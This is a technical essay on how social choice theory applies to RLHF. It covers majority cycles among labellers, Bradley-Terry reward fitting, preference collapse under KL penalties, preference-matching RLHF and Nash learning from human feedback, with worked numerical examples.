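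With unequal weights, the fractions are no longer uniformly distributed. Liu and colleagues therefore use the equivalent version of the Luce model in which each labeller gives each response an exponentially distributed time. They multiply together the sizes of the l largest sets. If the product is at least n^(l−1)(log n)², the sets almost certainly have a response in common, so y loses or ties. The probability of a smaller product is at most of order n^(−m/l), again up to logarithms. The bounds on the weights prevent any response from being strong or weak enough to change this order of magnitude.

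The theorem describes how fast the probability of a Condorcet winner declines, but it can't predict that probability for realistic numbers of responses. With three labellers and equal weights, the explicit upper bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 10^30 responses. Sauermann's formula shows that the true probability becomes small much sooner. But a strong favourite can delay the decline. Suppose one response has weight 100 and its rivals each have weight 1. With three labellers, the favourite is the Condorcet winner in about 97 per cent of panels if it has 100 rivals, and in about 29 per cent if it has 10,000. Liu and colleagues are right that even a response with a much larger weight eventually stops being a likely winner, but this can take far more responses than anyone will compare.

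### The panel and the population

In all these theorems, the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues cite the cycle theorem for a different claim, that a cycle becomes almost certain "as the annotator pool grows". That claim is false under the Luce model with unequal weights, where adding labellers makes cycles disappear.

Under the Luce model, the preference probabilities of the population that labellers come from follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model can reproduce all of them. This holds even under impartial culture, where every share is 50 per cent and giving every response the same reward matches them all. The assumptions behind the cycle theorem therefore guarantee that a perfect reward model of the population exists, and cycles appear only when a few labellers are used to represent it.

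For each of the two example populations, the table shows the chance that the majorities in a randomly drawn panel form a cycle when there are three responses. The first column of results is for impartial culture.

| Labellers | Equal weights | Consistent example | Cyclic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| 101 | 8.7% | below 0.0001% | 96% |

For three labellers in the consistent example, a cycle from A to B to C and back to A requires one labeller to rank them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. These rankings can be assigned to the labellers in six ways, so the probability is 6 × 0.45 × 0.043 × 0.067, or about 0.8 per cent. The cycle in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the total is 1.5 per cent.

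In both the consistent and cyclic examples, a larger panel is more likely to agree with the population's majorities, which form a cycle only in the cyclic example. Under impartial culture, the population is tied on every pair, so the panel's majorities depend on chance however many people take part, and the rate of cycles levels off at 8.8 per cent.

This also explains why a panel of fixed size always fails once there are enough responses. The weights must stay between A and B, so as the number of responses grows, many pairs become almost tied, and a small panel will get some of those majorities wrong. More labellers help as long as the responses remain clearly separated. If every population share is at least ten percentage points from 50 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 421 labellers are enough to get all 45 majorities among ten responses right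 with 99 per cent probability. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of labellers and responses grow together.

If a developer wants to match the population's preferences, cycles of this kind are sampling error, and a reward model that removes them is more accurate than one that preserves them. They are an obstacle only if the developer wants to match the majority preferences of those particular labellers.

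### How a whole population can have a cycle

The Luce model assumes that everyone draws their ranking from the same set of weights, so it leaves out one obvious source of cycles, which is differences in taste between groups. Suppose three groups are the same size. The first gives A, B and C weights of 100, 10 and 1, the second gives those weights to B, C and A, and the third gives them to C, A and B. A reward model could reproduce any one group's preferences exactly. But in the whole population, 61 per cent prefer A to B, 61 per cent prefer B to C, and 61 per cent prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each annotator their own utilities, and they create cycles in their synthetic data by varying part of those utilities between types of annotator.

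Sauermann identifies the population in which a Condorcet winner is least likely. It has n equally likely rankings, each of which starts at a different point on a circle of the n options and goes round in the same direction. A panel of three then has a winner with probability (3n − 2)/n², which is 3 per cent for 100 options, compared with 28 per cent under impartial culture. This refuted Gehrlein's claim that impartial culture was the worst case.

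There is also reason to expect fewer cycles in real groups than under impartial culture. Sauermann uses the example of friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. She does not find it surprising that they can usually agree on one, because some rentals are probably better than others by almost anyone's standards. Responses to a prompt also differ in quality, and a clearly wrong or incoherent answer is unlikely to form a cycle with good ones. Cycles seem more plausible among good answers with different strengths, such as a short one, a thorough one and a friendly one.

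Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and each simulated population was a random mix of those rankings. About 6 per cent of the populations had cyclic majority preferences. The exact figure is 1/16 if all mixes are equally likely. This is the share of possible populations that are cyclic. It would be the rate among real prompts only if real opinions were spread evenly over all possible mixes, which there is no reason to expect.

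In the other 94 per cent of mixes, some reward model can agree with every majority. But a reward model can match the exact probabilities only if the odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. The mixes that meet this condition form a surface with no volume, so a randomly chosen mix has zero probability of being on it. Exact matching is therefore impossible for almost every population in the simulation, including those without a cycle.

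### What changes when each pair has one label

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that well-known results about voting don't immediately apply to RLHF because the two settings differ. One difference is that an election collects a ballot from every voter, while a developer may collect only one label for each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), who also wrote the paper with the cycle theorems, build on this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating several standard axioms of social choice.

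Xiao and colleagues first consider the case where each prompt has only two responses, which makes cycles impossible. Some public datasets are like this, but not all of the training data behind advanced models is. In one OpenAI project they cite, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. If one labeller ranks the whole list, these pairs can't form a cycle either. But Xiao and colleagues know of no requirement that labellers provide a complete ranking, so they assume only that exactly one labeller judges each pair. Under this assumption, different labellers may judge different pairs, and even one person's choices may form a cycle.

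Every recorded preference probability is then 0 or 1. Under this assumption, the Bradley-Terry fit is provably pairwise majority consistent and Condorcet consistent. If the recorded labels follow a single ranking, the fit recovers it, and if one response wins all its comparisons, the fit puts it first. This is because a response's Borda score is now the number of comparisons it wins, so a response that wins all of them has the highest possible score. The kind of error in the earlier example with five labellers, where the fit put X above the Condorcet winner Z, therefore can't happen.

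Raising the reward of a response that never loses always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. A mild penalty on large rewards solves this, and the fitted rewards still rank responses by their number of wins.

The theorem does not make cycles less likely. Xiao and colleagues point out that any cycle that can occur with many labellers can also occur with one label per pair. If three labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three responses the same reward, even though the only label on each pair favours one response over the other. They acknowledge that this violates Pareto optimality.

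A more serious limitation is that the "majority" for each pair is now one person. Suppose three people, drawn at random from the consistent example, each label a different pair. The probability that their labels agree with all three population majorities is 2/3 × 3/4 × 6/7, or 43 per cent. A wins both of its comparisons 57 per cent of the time. The labels form a cycle 14 per cent of the time, although the population has none. That is about nine times the rate for three people who each rank all three responses. A fit that matches the labels will therefore often differ from the population's majorities. In practice, a reward model shares features across many prompts, so labels on other prompts may correct some of these errors, but the theorem does not cover this.

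When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose fitting the reward model to the majority label, which leads to the Copeland rule again. They prove that, if everyone provides a complete ranking and each response can have its own reward, the result satisfies Pareto optimality and both kinds of majority consistency. Under the same conditions, it also ranks a response first whenever more than half of people do. They call standard RLHF's success on the majority axioms "largely incidental", because it results from hiring only one labeller per pair to save money. Developers who later pay for more labels per pair could lose these properties unless they also change how they fit the reward model.

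This result doesn't fully explain why RLHF works. It shows that a particular failure of the fit does not occur under a common way of collecting labels, but it doesn't show that avoiding this failure is what makes the resulting models useful. It also concerns only the order of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues introduce a separate axiom for proportions, which requires a method to return a distribution that agrees with every pairwise preference whenever one exists. They prove that such a distribution exists exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF's reward model satisfies this axiom, but the axiom requires nothing for populations whose preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry.

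### Counting cycles in real data

Measuring how often majority preferences form cycles requires at least three responses to each prompt and labels from several people on every pair of responses. Majorities can form a cycle even when each person's choices are consistent, so a high rate of inconsistency in individuals or AI judges doesn't show how often majority cycles occur. One person might choose A over B, B over C and C over A out of carelessness, or because a different feature stood out in each comparison. An AI model acting as a judge can also make inconsistent choices of this kind.

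Even with the right kind of data, the raw count of cycles can be too high or too low. With three labellers per prompt, 1.5 per cent of panels from the consistent example would show a cycle that does not exist in the population, and 81 per cent of panels from the cyclic example would fail to show the population's cycle. A fairer test would compare the observed rate of cycles with the rate a fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts for panels of the same size. Only an excess over that prediction would be evidence of cycles in the population.

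Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which documents a cycle in a large electorate, as evidence that cycles occur in practice. One example doesn't show how often they occur. The agreement cost that Dong and colleagues measured on jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues doesn't show this either, since it can be positive when there are no cycles. Researchers could count majority cycles directly in the joke and sushi datasets, which contain many people's opinions of the same items. But tastes in jokes and sushi may form cycles more or less often than opinions of a chatbot's answers.

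## Reward maximisation with a penalty, and the penalty that restores matching

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model reproduces every preference probability. RLHF still has to turn the rewards into a policy, and even a perfectly trained policy can fail to match people's preferences. The size of the mismatch depends on the reference policy and on tau, the weight of the KL penalty.

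### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned policy gives to response y, and ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives it. For one prompt, training maximises the average over the policy's own responses of

r(y) − tau × log(π(y) / ref(y))

To find the best policy, we define a candidate

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/tau) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/tau) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = tau × log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + tau × log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

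tau × log Z − tau × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π* is the unique optimum. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the same formula. This policy is also the target of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that tunes the policy on comparisons without training a separate reward model.

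RLHF therefore raises each response's strength, exp r(y), to the power 1/tau and multiplies the result by the reference probability. The table applies this to the consistent example, where the strengths are 6, 3 and 1 and the preference-matching policy gives the responses probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

| Reference policy, A / B / C (%) | tau | Tuned policy, A / B / C (%) |
|---|---|---|
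| 33 / 33 / 33 | 2 | 47 / 33 / 19 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.5 | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 1 | 46 / 35 / 19 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1 | 78 / 20 / 2 |

With a uniform reference and tau equal to 1, the tuned policy matches the preferences exactly. Lowering tau to 0.1 raises the strengths to the tenth power, which gives A almost all the probability. With tau equal to 1 and a reference that favours C, the tuned policy produces C almost twice as often as exact matching requires.

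In the last row, the reference policy already matches people's preferences exactly, and RLHF undoes the match. It multiplies probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent by strengths of 6, 3 and 1, so it counts the same preferences twice. If a pretrained model has learned from its training text roughly how people's opinions divide, RLHF would make it more one-sided than those people.

### When the tuned policy matches

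For the tuned policy to match, ref(y) × exp(r(y)/tau) must be proportional to exp r(y). This means that

ref(y) must be proportional to exp((1 − 1/tau) × r(y))

If tau is 1, the exponent is zero and the reference policy has to be uniform. If tau is 2, the reference has to favour the responses people prefer, but less strongly than people do. In the consistent example, it would have to give 47 per cent to A, 33 to B and 19 to C. If tau is 0.5, it has to favour the responses people like less, with 11 per cent for A, 22 for B and 67 for C. When tau is below 1, an exact match therefore requires a reference policy that ranks the responses in the opposite order to people.

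Xiao, Li and colleagues, who introduced preference matching in a 2024 paper, prove that standard RLHF does not produce the matching policy. The exceptions above are consistent with their theorem because it requires a penalty that works for any rewards, and a reference that suits one set of rewards will not suit another. Only a uniform reference with tau equal to 1 works for all rewards.

Xiao and colleagues find that the bias remains if a developer keeps the reference policy but replaces the KL divergence with another of the f-divergences, a broad family of distance measures that includes KL. The optimum is still the reference probability multiplied by a function of the reward, but that function is exponential only for KL. The other f-divergences therefore fail to match human preferences even when the reference is uniform and tau is 1. With the chi-squared divergence, for instance, the consistent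 example comes out at 47, 36 and 17 per cent. Stopping the training early can reduce the bias, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the training objective still has the wrong optimum.

### Preference collapse

With two responses, the formula for the optimum reduces to a rule about odds:

tuned odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/tau)

Both factors can drive the tuned policy to an extreme where it virtually ignores some people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and they use the term mainly when the reference policy causes it.

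A small tau causes collapse by exaggerating the majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal policy for two outcomes and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". The size of the effect depends on both tau and the split. With a uniform reference and tau equal to 0.1, a 70/30 split becomes 99.98/0.02, a 55/45 split becomes 88/12, and a 51/49 split becomes only 60/40. In the paper's example, a writer has no strong preference between two synonyms, but the tuned model would choose one of them nearly all the time. That holds for a very small tau or a very lopsided reference. If the writer has no preference at all and the reference is balanced, the tuned model is balanced too.

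A lopsided reference policy can cause collapse at any tau. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea. With tau equal to 1, the tuned model's odds of suggesting coffee are 99 × 3/7, or about 42 to 1, so it suggests coffee 98 per cent of the time. The majority's preference almost disappears here, whereas the University of Pennsylvania, announcing the paper's publication in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, describes preference collapse as favouring majority opinions over minority ones.

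Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided references in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and computed one response's share of the pair's total probability. This share was usually close to 0 or 1 under the reference policy, but was spread much more evenly under the reward model. They are unsure of the cause but suspect length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of one half, a response with 20 more tokens is about a million times less likely.

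I would be wrong to read these shares as the model's opinions, since they compare exact strings.

There may be thousands of ways to recommend tea, each with a tiny probability, and together they may be about as likely as all the ways to recommend coffee. If every tea recommendation has one reward and every coffee recommendation another, the odds rule applies to the total probabilities. The reference policy then needs to be balanced only between the two drinks, not across all strings. This is a much weaker requirement, although pretraining does not ensure that a model meets it.

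Collapse can also come from the way training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it arises naturally when training maximises average reward over final outputs. Suppose two responses are equally good and a third is worse. Every mixture of the two good ones has the same average reward, so nothing in the objective keeps them balanced. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the more frequent of the two gains more from each update, so the gap widens. Developers usually respond with a stronger KL penalty, early stopping or a higher sampling temperature, but according to the paper, collapse persists even under careful tuning.

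### Replacing the reference with an entropy term

The KL penalty combines two terms. Since log(π/ref) equals log π − log ref, subtracting tau × KL adds tau × (−log π(y)), which rewards the policy for spreading out, and tau × log ref(y), which rewards it for staying close to the reference. Preference-matching RLHF, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps only the spreading term and fixes its weight at 1. It maximises the average of

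r(y) − log π(y)

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. With tau equal to 1 and the reference removed, the earlier derivation gives an optimal policy of exp r(y) divided by the sum of exp r over all responses. This is exactly the preference-matching policy.

The consistent example shows why this works. When the policy produces the three responses 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, they are worth log(6/0.6), log(3/0.3) and log(1/0.1). All three equal log 10, or 2.30, so moving a little probability from one response to another does not improve the objective. If the policy instead produced A 70 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, A would be worth 2.15 and B 2.71, so moving probability from A to B would improve it.

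Xiao and colleagues also ask which other penalties would work. They replace −log π with an unknown function R(π) and look for every R that makes the matching policy optimal for any rewards. At the optimum, a small change in any response's probability must have the same effect on the objective, which gives

r + R(π) + π R'(π) = constant

A matching policy has r = log π + constant, so R(π) + π R'(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. Differentiating gives the equation

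π R''(π) + 2 R'(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives the complete family:

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π

The constants can depend on the prompt, and C2 can also depend on the response, but neither changes the optimum. C1 adds the same amount for every policy. So does C2/π, because averaging it over the policy cancels π and leaves the sum of the C2 values. Every penalty in the family therefore has the same effect as entropy.

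Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older method, uses the same term with an adjustable weight. Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as free of tuning because the weight must be 1. This is true only if the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 0.69 means that two thirds of people prefer the response with the higher reward. Although adding a constant to every reward has no effect, rescaling the rewards changes the resulting percentages. If early stopping or a penalty on large rewards halves every gap in the consistent example, a weight of 1 gives 47, 33 and 19 per cent.

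The paper extends the result to preference models in which some other increasing function g replaces the exponential, and gives a matching penalty for each g. In general, the formula also requires g(r) to sum to 1 over the responses. For example, if g(r) = r, the penalty amounts to subtracting half the sum of the squared probabilities. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimum is to choose them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, which matches the preferences. If the rewards are 6, 3 and 1, the preferences are the same but the optimum is to choose A every time. The exponential avoids this problem because rescaling exp r only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the optimum.

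Entropy also has a justification unrelated to matching. Xiao and colleagues show that their objective is equivalent to maximising the worst-case average reward when an adversary can lower the rewards within a limit. In one version with three responses, the exponentials of the adversary's cuts can add up to at most 3, so the adversary can cut one reward by up to log 3 or spread smaller cuts across several. In the consistent example, a policy that always produces A can fall from an average reward of 1.79 to 0.69, while the matching policy falls from 1.40 to 1.20. A developer who distrusts the reward model might therefore want the entropy term even if representing minorities is not a goal.

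### Why the reference policy is hard to give up

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this objective, it stopped producing natural sentences. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. On 12,500 test samples, perplexity was 2,344 for preference-matching RLHF and about 7 for standard RLHF. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48.

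They attribute this to the sheer number of meaningless strings. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Suppose one of them is a good answer and every other string has a reward lower by 100, an enormous gap. The policy that matches these rewards would still produce nonsense almost 4,000 times as often as the good answer. Reward models are also trained on little nonsense and may score it inaccurately. Under standard RLHF, the reference policy keeps the output readable by giving such strings almost no probability, though it also introduces bias between good answers.

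The same arithmetic creates a subtler problem among meaningful answers. If C in the consistent example can be phrased in 20 equally good ways, and A and B in only one way each, the strengths are 6 for A, 3 for B and 20 for all versions of C together. A policy that matches string by string then produces C 69 per cent of the time. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which painting half of a city's buses another colour appears to increase bus travel. To match opinions, a developer would first have to group the phrasings of each answer.

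Xiao and colleagues developed conditional preference-matching RLHF to deal with nonsense, using the reference policy as a filter. In the general version, the developer chooses a set of acceptable responses. The penalty is the usual −log π(y) inside the set and −log(π(y)/ε) outside it, where ε is a small number. This multiplies the optimal probability of every unacceptable response by ε before normalisation. They prove that, for any such set, the policy matches preferences exactly among the acceptable responses. As ε approaches zero, the probability of producing an unacceptable response also approaches zero.

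In their experiments, they accept a response if its reference probability is at least a threshold α. For rejected responses, they set ε to the reference probability, which gives the ordinary KL penalty with τ = 1. If α is 1, almost every response falls below the threshold and the method becomes standard RLHF.

The result depends heavily on the threshold, alpha. In the consistent example, the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. If alpha is 0.2 or lower, all three pass and the policy matches people's preferences exactly, at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If alpha is 0.25, A fails, its strength falls from 6 to 1.2, and the policy becomes 23, 58 and 19 per cent. Standard RLHF would have given A 46 per cent. The conditional method can therefore match preferences less closely than the penalty it replaces when the reference model rarely produces people's favourite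 response. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of judging naturalness is somewhat arbitrary.

The thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are also very high for whole responses. No more than three responses can each have a probability of at least 0.3, and a paragraph of text will almost never reach even 0.1. The threshold may instead apply to each token, which would explain why changing it had such a clear effect. In that case, exact matching is guaranteed only for responses in which every token meets the threshold, so one unusual word would exclude a response.

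### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues compared the conditional method with standard RLHF on a public dataset of comparisons between assistant responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20 per cent of the data for the initial fine-tuning, 40 per cent for the reward model and 40 per cent for tuning the policy.

Their main metric is the preference-matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generate two responses and compare how the policy and the reward model divide probability between them. The metric is the KL divergence between these two splits, averaged over prompts, and is zero for a perfect match. They divide the rewards by a scale factor, beta, which for standard RLHF has the same effect on the optimum as setting tau to beta. The table gives their results for standard RLHF and for the best of the three thresholds. The percentage reductions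 are calculated from those figures.

| Model | beta | Standard RLHF | Best conditional result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

The conditional method did better in all six cases. The improvement of 29 to 41 per cent that Xiao and colleagues report is for each model's best setting. The 41 per cent figure comes from runs with beta equal to 0.1, where the target is a much sharper version of the fitted preference probabilities, with the odds raised to the tenth power. With beta equal to 1, as their theory requires, the improvements were 24 and 30 per cent.

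None of the models came close to an exact match. If a policy always produced the same response from a pair that the reward model rated equally, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69. The best result in the table is about that large, and the best Llama result with beta equal to 1 is more than twice as large. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which these runs evidently did not come close to reaching.

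Better matching also made the text less fluent. With beta equal to 1 and alpha equal to 0.3, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.64, compared with 4.82 for standard RLHF. Its average response length was 254, up from 108. Lowering alpha to 0.1 raised perplexity to 10.73 and made the match worse. The average length in runs at that setting was always 256 or 257, which suggests that many responses hit a length limit.

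More strangely, the method lowered entropy from 1.05 to 0.79 in the same comparison (alpha = 0.3), although its objective rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that are already likely under the reference model. That is plausible, but the lower divergence still did not come with more varied output. Their metrics measure agreement with the reward model rather than with people, and leave out average reward and human ratings, so they do not show whether users would like the responses better or worse.

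Later studies mostly examine diversity rather than matching. In the consistent example, a policy that produced each response a third of the time would be more diverse than the matching policy but would represent people's preferences less accurately. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that SPL, its alternative to RLHF, produces more varied text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, reduces the diversity of summaries within and across prompts. But it also finds that mode collapse is not inevitable in language models, and that some models are more diverse than the human data they should resemble. A method that only increased diversity would make those models a worse match for the data.

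### Whether a policy should match preferences

The case for matching is strongest when opinion is almost evenly divided, as in the 51 to 49 split that Xiao and colleagues describe. A matching policy would give the minority's answer 49 per cent of the time, while a policy that always follows the majority would never give it. A small shift in opinion would change the matching policy's output only slightly, but could reverse the output of the other policy.

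*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* notes that a model that has lost diversity may struggle with hard problems that require several different attempts. Anyone who uses a language model to simulate survey answers or generate a large set of examples also needs its outputs to appear in realistic proportions.

But a person who asks a question once sees only one response from the distribution. In the consistent example, a policy that always produces A gives people their first choice 60 per cent of the time, while the matching policy does so only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If people compared one response from each policy, the policy that always produces A would win about 59 per cent of the time, counting identical responses as half a win. A developer who judges models by such comparisons would therefore reject the matching policy.

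With two responses, matching satisfies only slightly fewer people than always giving the majority's answer when opinion is close. At 51 to 49, matching satisfies 50.02 per cent of people and the majority's answer satisfies 51 per cent. The gap is widest at 75 to 25, where the figures are 62.5 and 75. Matching spreads satisfaction more evenly between the two groups, but it never increases the total. Whether matching is worthwhile depends on how much one values giving everybody some chance of a suitable answer.

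For the restaurant chain that wants to know how its customers divide between two dishes, a single response saying that about 90 per cent prefer one dish would be more useful than a matching policy. With a matching policy, the chain would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the split. For many contested questions, a response that describes the disagreement would also serve a user better than one side of it drawn at random. If the prompt reveals something about the user, the model can take that into account. For example, if someone has just said that they avoid caffeine, the model should not recommend coffee as often as people in general prefer it.

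Xiao and colleagues do not aim to match preferences on questions with a correct answer, but their penalty has the same weight for every prompt. If 30 per cent of labellers prefer a response that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a matching policy will name Sydney 30 per cent of the time when it chooses between that response and the correct one. To avoid this, a developer would need to recognise matters of opinion and apply the entropy term only to them, but many prompts mix opinion with fact.

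Some minority preferences are harmful. If 5 per cent of labellers prefer an abusive reply, a policy that matches the labellers' preferences will produce abuse in about 50,000 of every million such conversations. Excluding those replies is reasonable, but then the developer is deciding which preferences count, and the policy matches only the ones that remain. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* raises a related objection to alignment with "human values" in general, that one must first ask which humans and whose values. Even a policy that exactly matches a pool of labellers may represent the wider public poorly.

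Others judge RLHF by how much its responses benefit people on average. Gölz and colleagues found in 2025 that, by this standard, RLHF can fall exponentially far short of the best policy when people's preferences differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses used for comparisons and those that the reference policy tends to produce, rather than to RLHF itself. Its analysis assumes that the developer limits the range of the rewards. RLHF could therefore be a decent method for maximising average benefit and still fail to match preferences.

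### When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails

This section has so far assumed that the reward model is exactly right. If it is not, preference-matching RLHF reproduces its errors. In the cyclic example, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, −0.27 for B and 0 for C. Their exponentials are 1.31, 0.76 and 1, so the matching policy produces A, B and C about 43, 25 and 33 per cent of the time, whereas the first-choice shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent.

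The policy produces A more often than C, although equal numbers of people rank each of them first and 60 per cent prefer C to A. A heavier entropy term would bring the three probabilities closer together, but at any weight A would remain more likely than C because it has the higher reward.

The errors are still fairly small, since no response is more than eight percentage points from its first-choice share. With the same rewards, a uniform reference and tau equal to 0.1, standard RLHF would give A about 93 per cent, B about 0.4 per cent and C about 6 per cent. An error in the gap between two rewards multiplies the odds between those responses by exp(error/tau), so a small tau magnifies the reward model's mistakes as well as real preferences.

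A developer who wants a model to match first-choice shares can avoid the cycle by fine-tuning it to imitate people's favourite responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives some evidence that this works in practice. In its experiments with survey answers and computer programs, models started out too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and further fine-tuning moved their diversity towards the target in both cases.

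## Nash learning: competing to be preferred

No reward model can represent the cyclic example, but its three preference probabilities fully describe its majorities, and a developer could tune a policy on those probabilities directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. The method, NLHF, replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game can do better by changing only their own strategy.

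### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues suggest building the preference model by prompting a language model to choose the better of two answers, then training it on human comparisons. With unlimited data and perfect training, its estimate for one pair does not depend on how often the developer sampled the other pairs, whereas a fitted reward can change with the choice of pairs.

To compare two policies, we draw one response from each and find the probability that a random person prefers the response from π to the one from π'. We call this the win rate of π against π' and write it as P(π over π'). In the cyclic example, a policy that always gives A wins 80 per cent of the time against B and 40 per cent against C, so its win rate against an even mix of B and C is 60 per cent.

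Nash learning looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π' of P(π over π')

Nash learning rates each policy by its win rate against its toughest opponent and picks the policy with the highest rating. Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no rating can exceed one half. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy reaches one half. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. To check a candidate, we only need to test it against opponents that always give the same response, because its win rate against an opponent that mixes responses is an average of its win rates against each response in the mix.

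Social choice theorists knew this solution long before anyone applied it to language models. Kreweras described it in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in 1984 under the name "maximal lottery", a probability distribution over the options that beats or ties with every other distribution. This method scores each contest by its margin, the number of people who prefer one option minus the number who prefer the other. The margin is P − 1/2 on a different scale, so the two games have the same equilibria. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, provided that indifferent people pick either response equally often. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, the developer has to randomise the order.

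Because of this connection, known results about maximal lotteries also apply to Nash learning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions when restated for random outcomes. Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by duplicates. If C can be phrased in 20 equally good ways, the phrasings together get the probability that C had with one phrasing. String-by-string preference matching instead raised C's total from 10 to 69 per cent in the consistent example.

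### Training towards the equilibrium

If a developer keeps training each new policy to beat the last one, the policies can cycle without settling. In the cyclic example, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. An old method called fictitious play avoids this by training each new policy against the average of all the earlier ones, and this average converges to an equilibrium. With language models, however, storing and sampling from every earlier policy takes a lot of memory and compute.

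The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference policy. It solves a version of the game in which both players pay a KL penalty, which guarantees a unique equilibrium. Each round starts by blending the two policies:

blend(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1 − eta × tau) × ref(y)^(eta × tau)

where eta is the step size. The algorithm then finds each response's win rate against the blend, and the new policy gives y a probability proportional to

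blend(y) × exp(eta × P(y over blend))

Responses that often beat the blend therefore gain probability, while the reference policy pulls the new policy back a little each time. In many standard methods for such games, only the average of the policies converges, and the policies themselves can keep circling the equilibrium. With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges, and with a suitable sequence of step sizes, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(tau² × (T + 1)). For tau equal to 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. Convergence may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for each response.

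For a real language model, Munos and colleagues approximate these steps with reinforcement learning. They sample one response from the current policy and another from an opponent, and use the preference model's estimate as the reward, along with a KL penalty. The opponent is the current policy when a parameter beta is 0, the reference policy when beta is 1, and a blend of the two for values in between.

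They tested this on summarising online posts from the TL;DR dataset, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge 14 trained models against one another. The model with beta equal to 0.125 beat all 13 others. It won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF baseline and 59.2 per cent with the model trained by pure self-play. The model trained only against the reference did worse even against the reference, winning 94.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 98.2 per cent for the model trained against the blended opponent. The results also contain a majority cycle among RLHF, self-play and the model with beta equal to 0.5, but its largest majority is 51.1 per cent, so it may well be noise.

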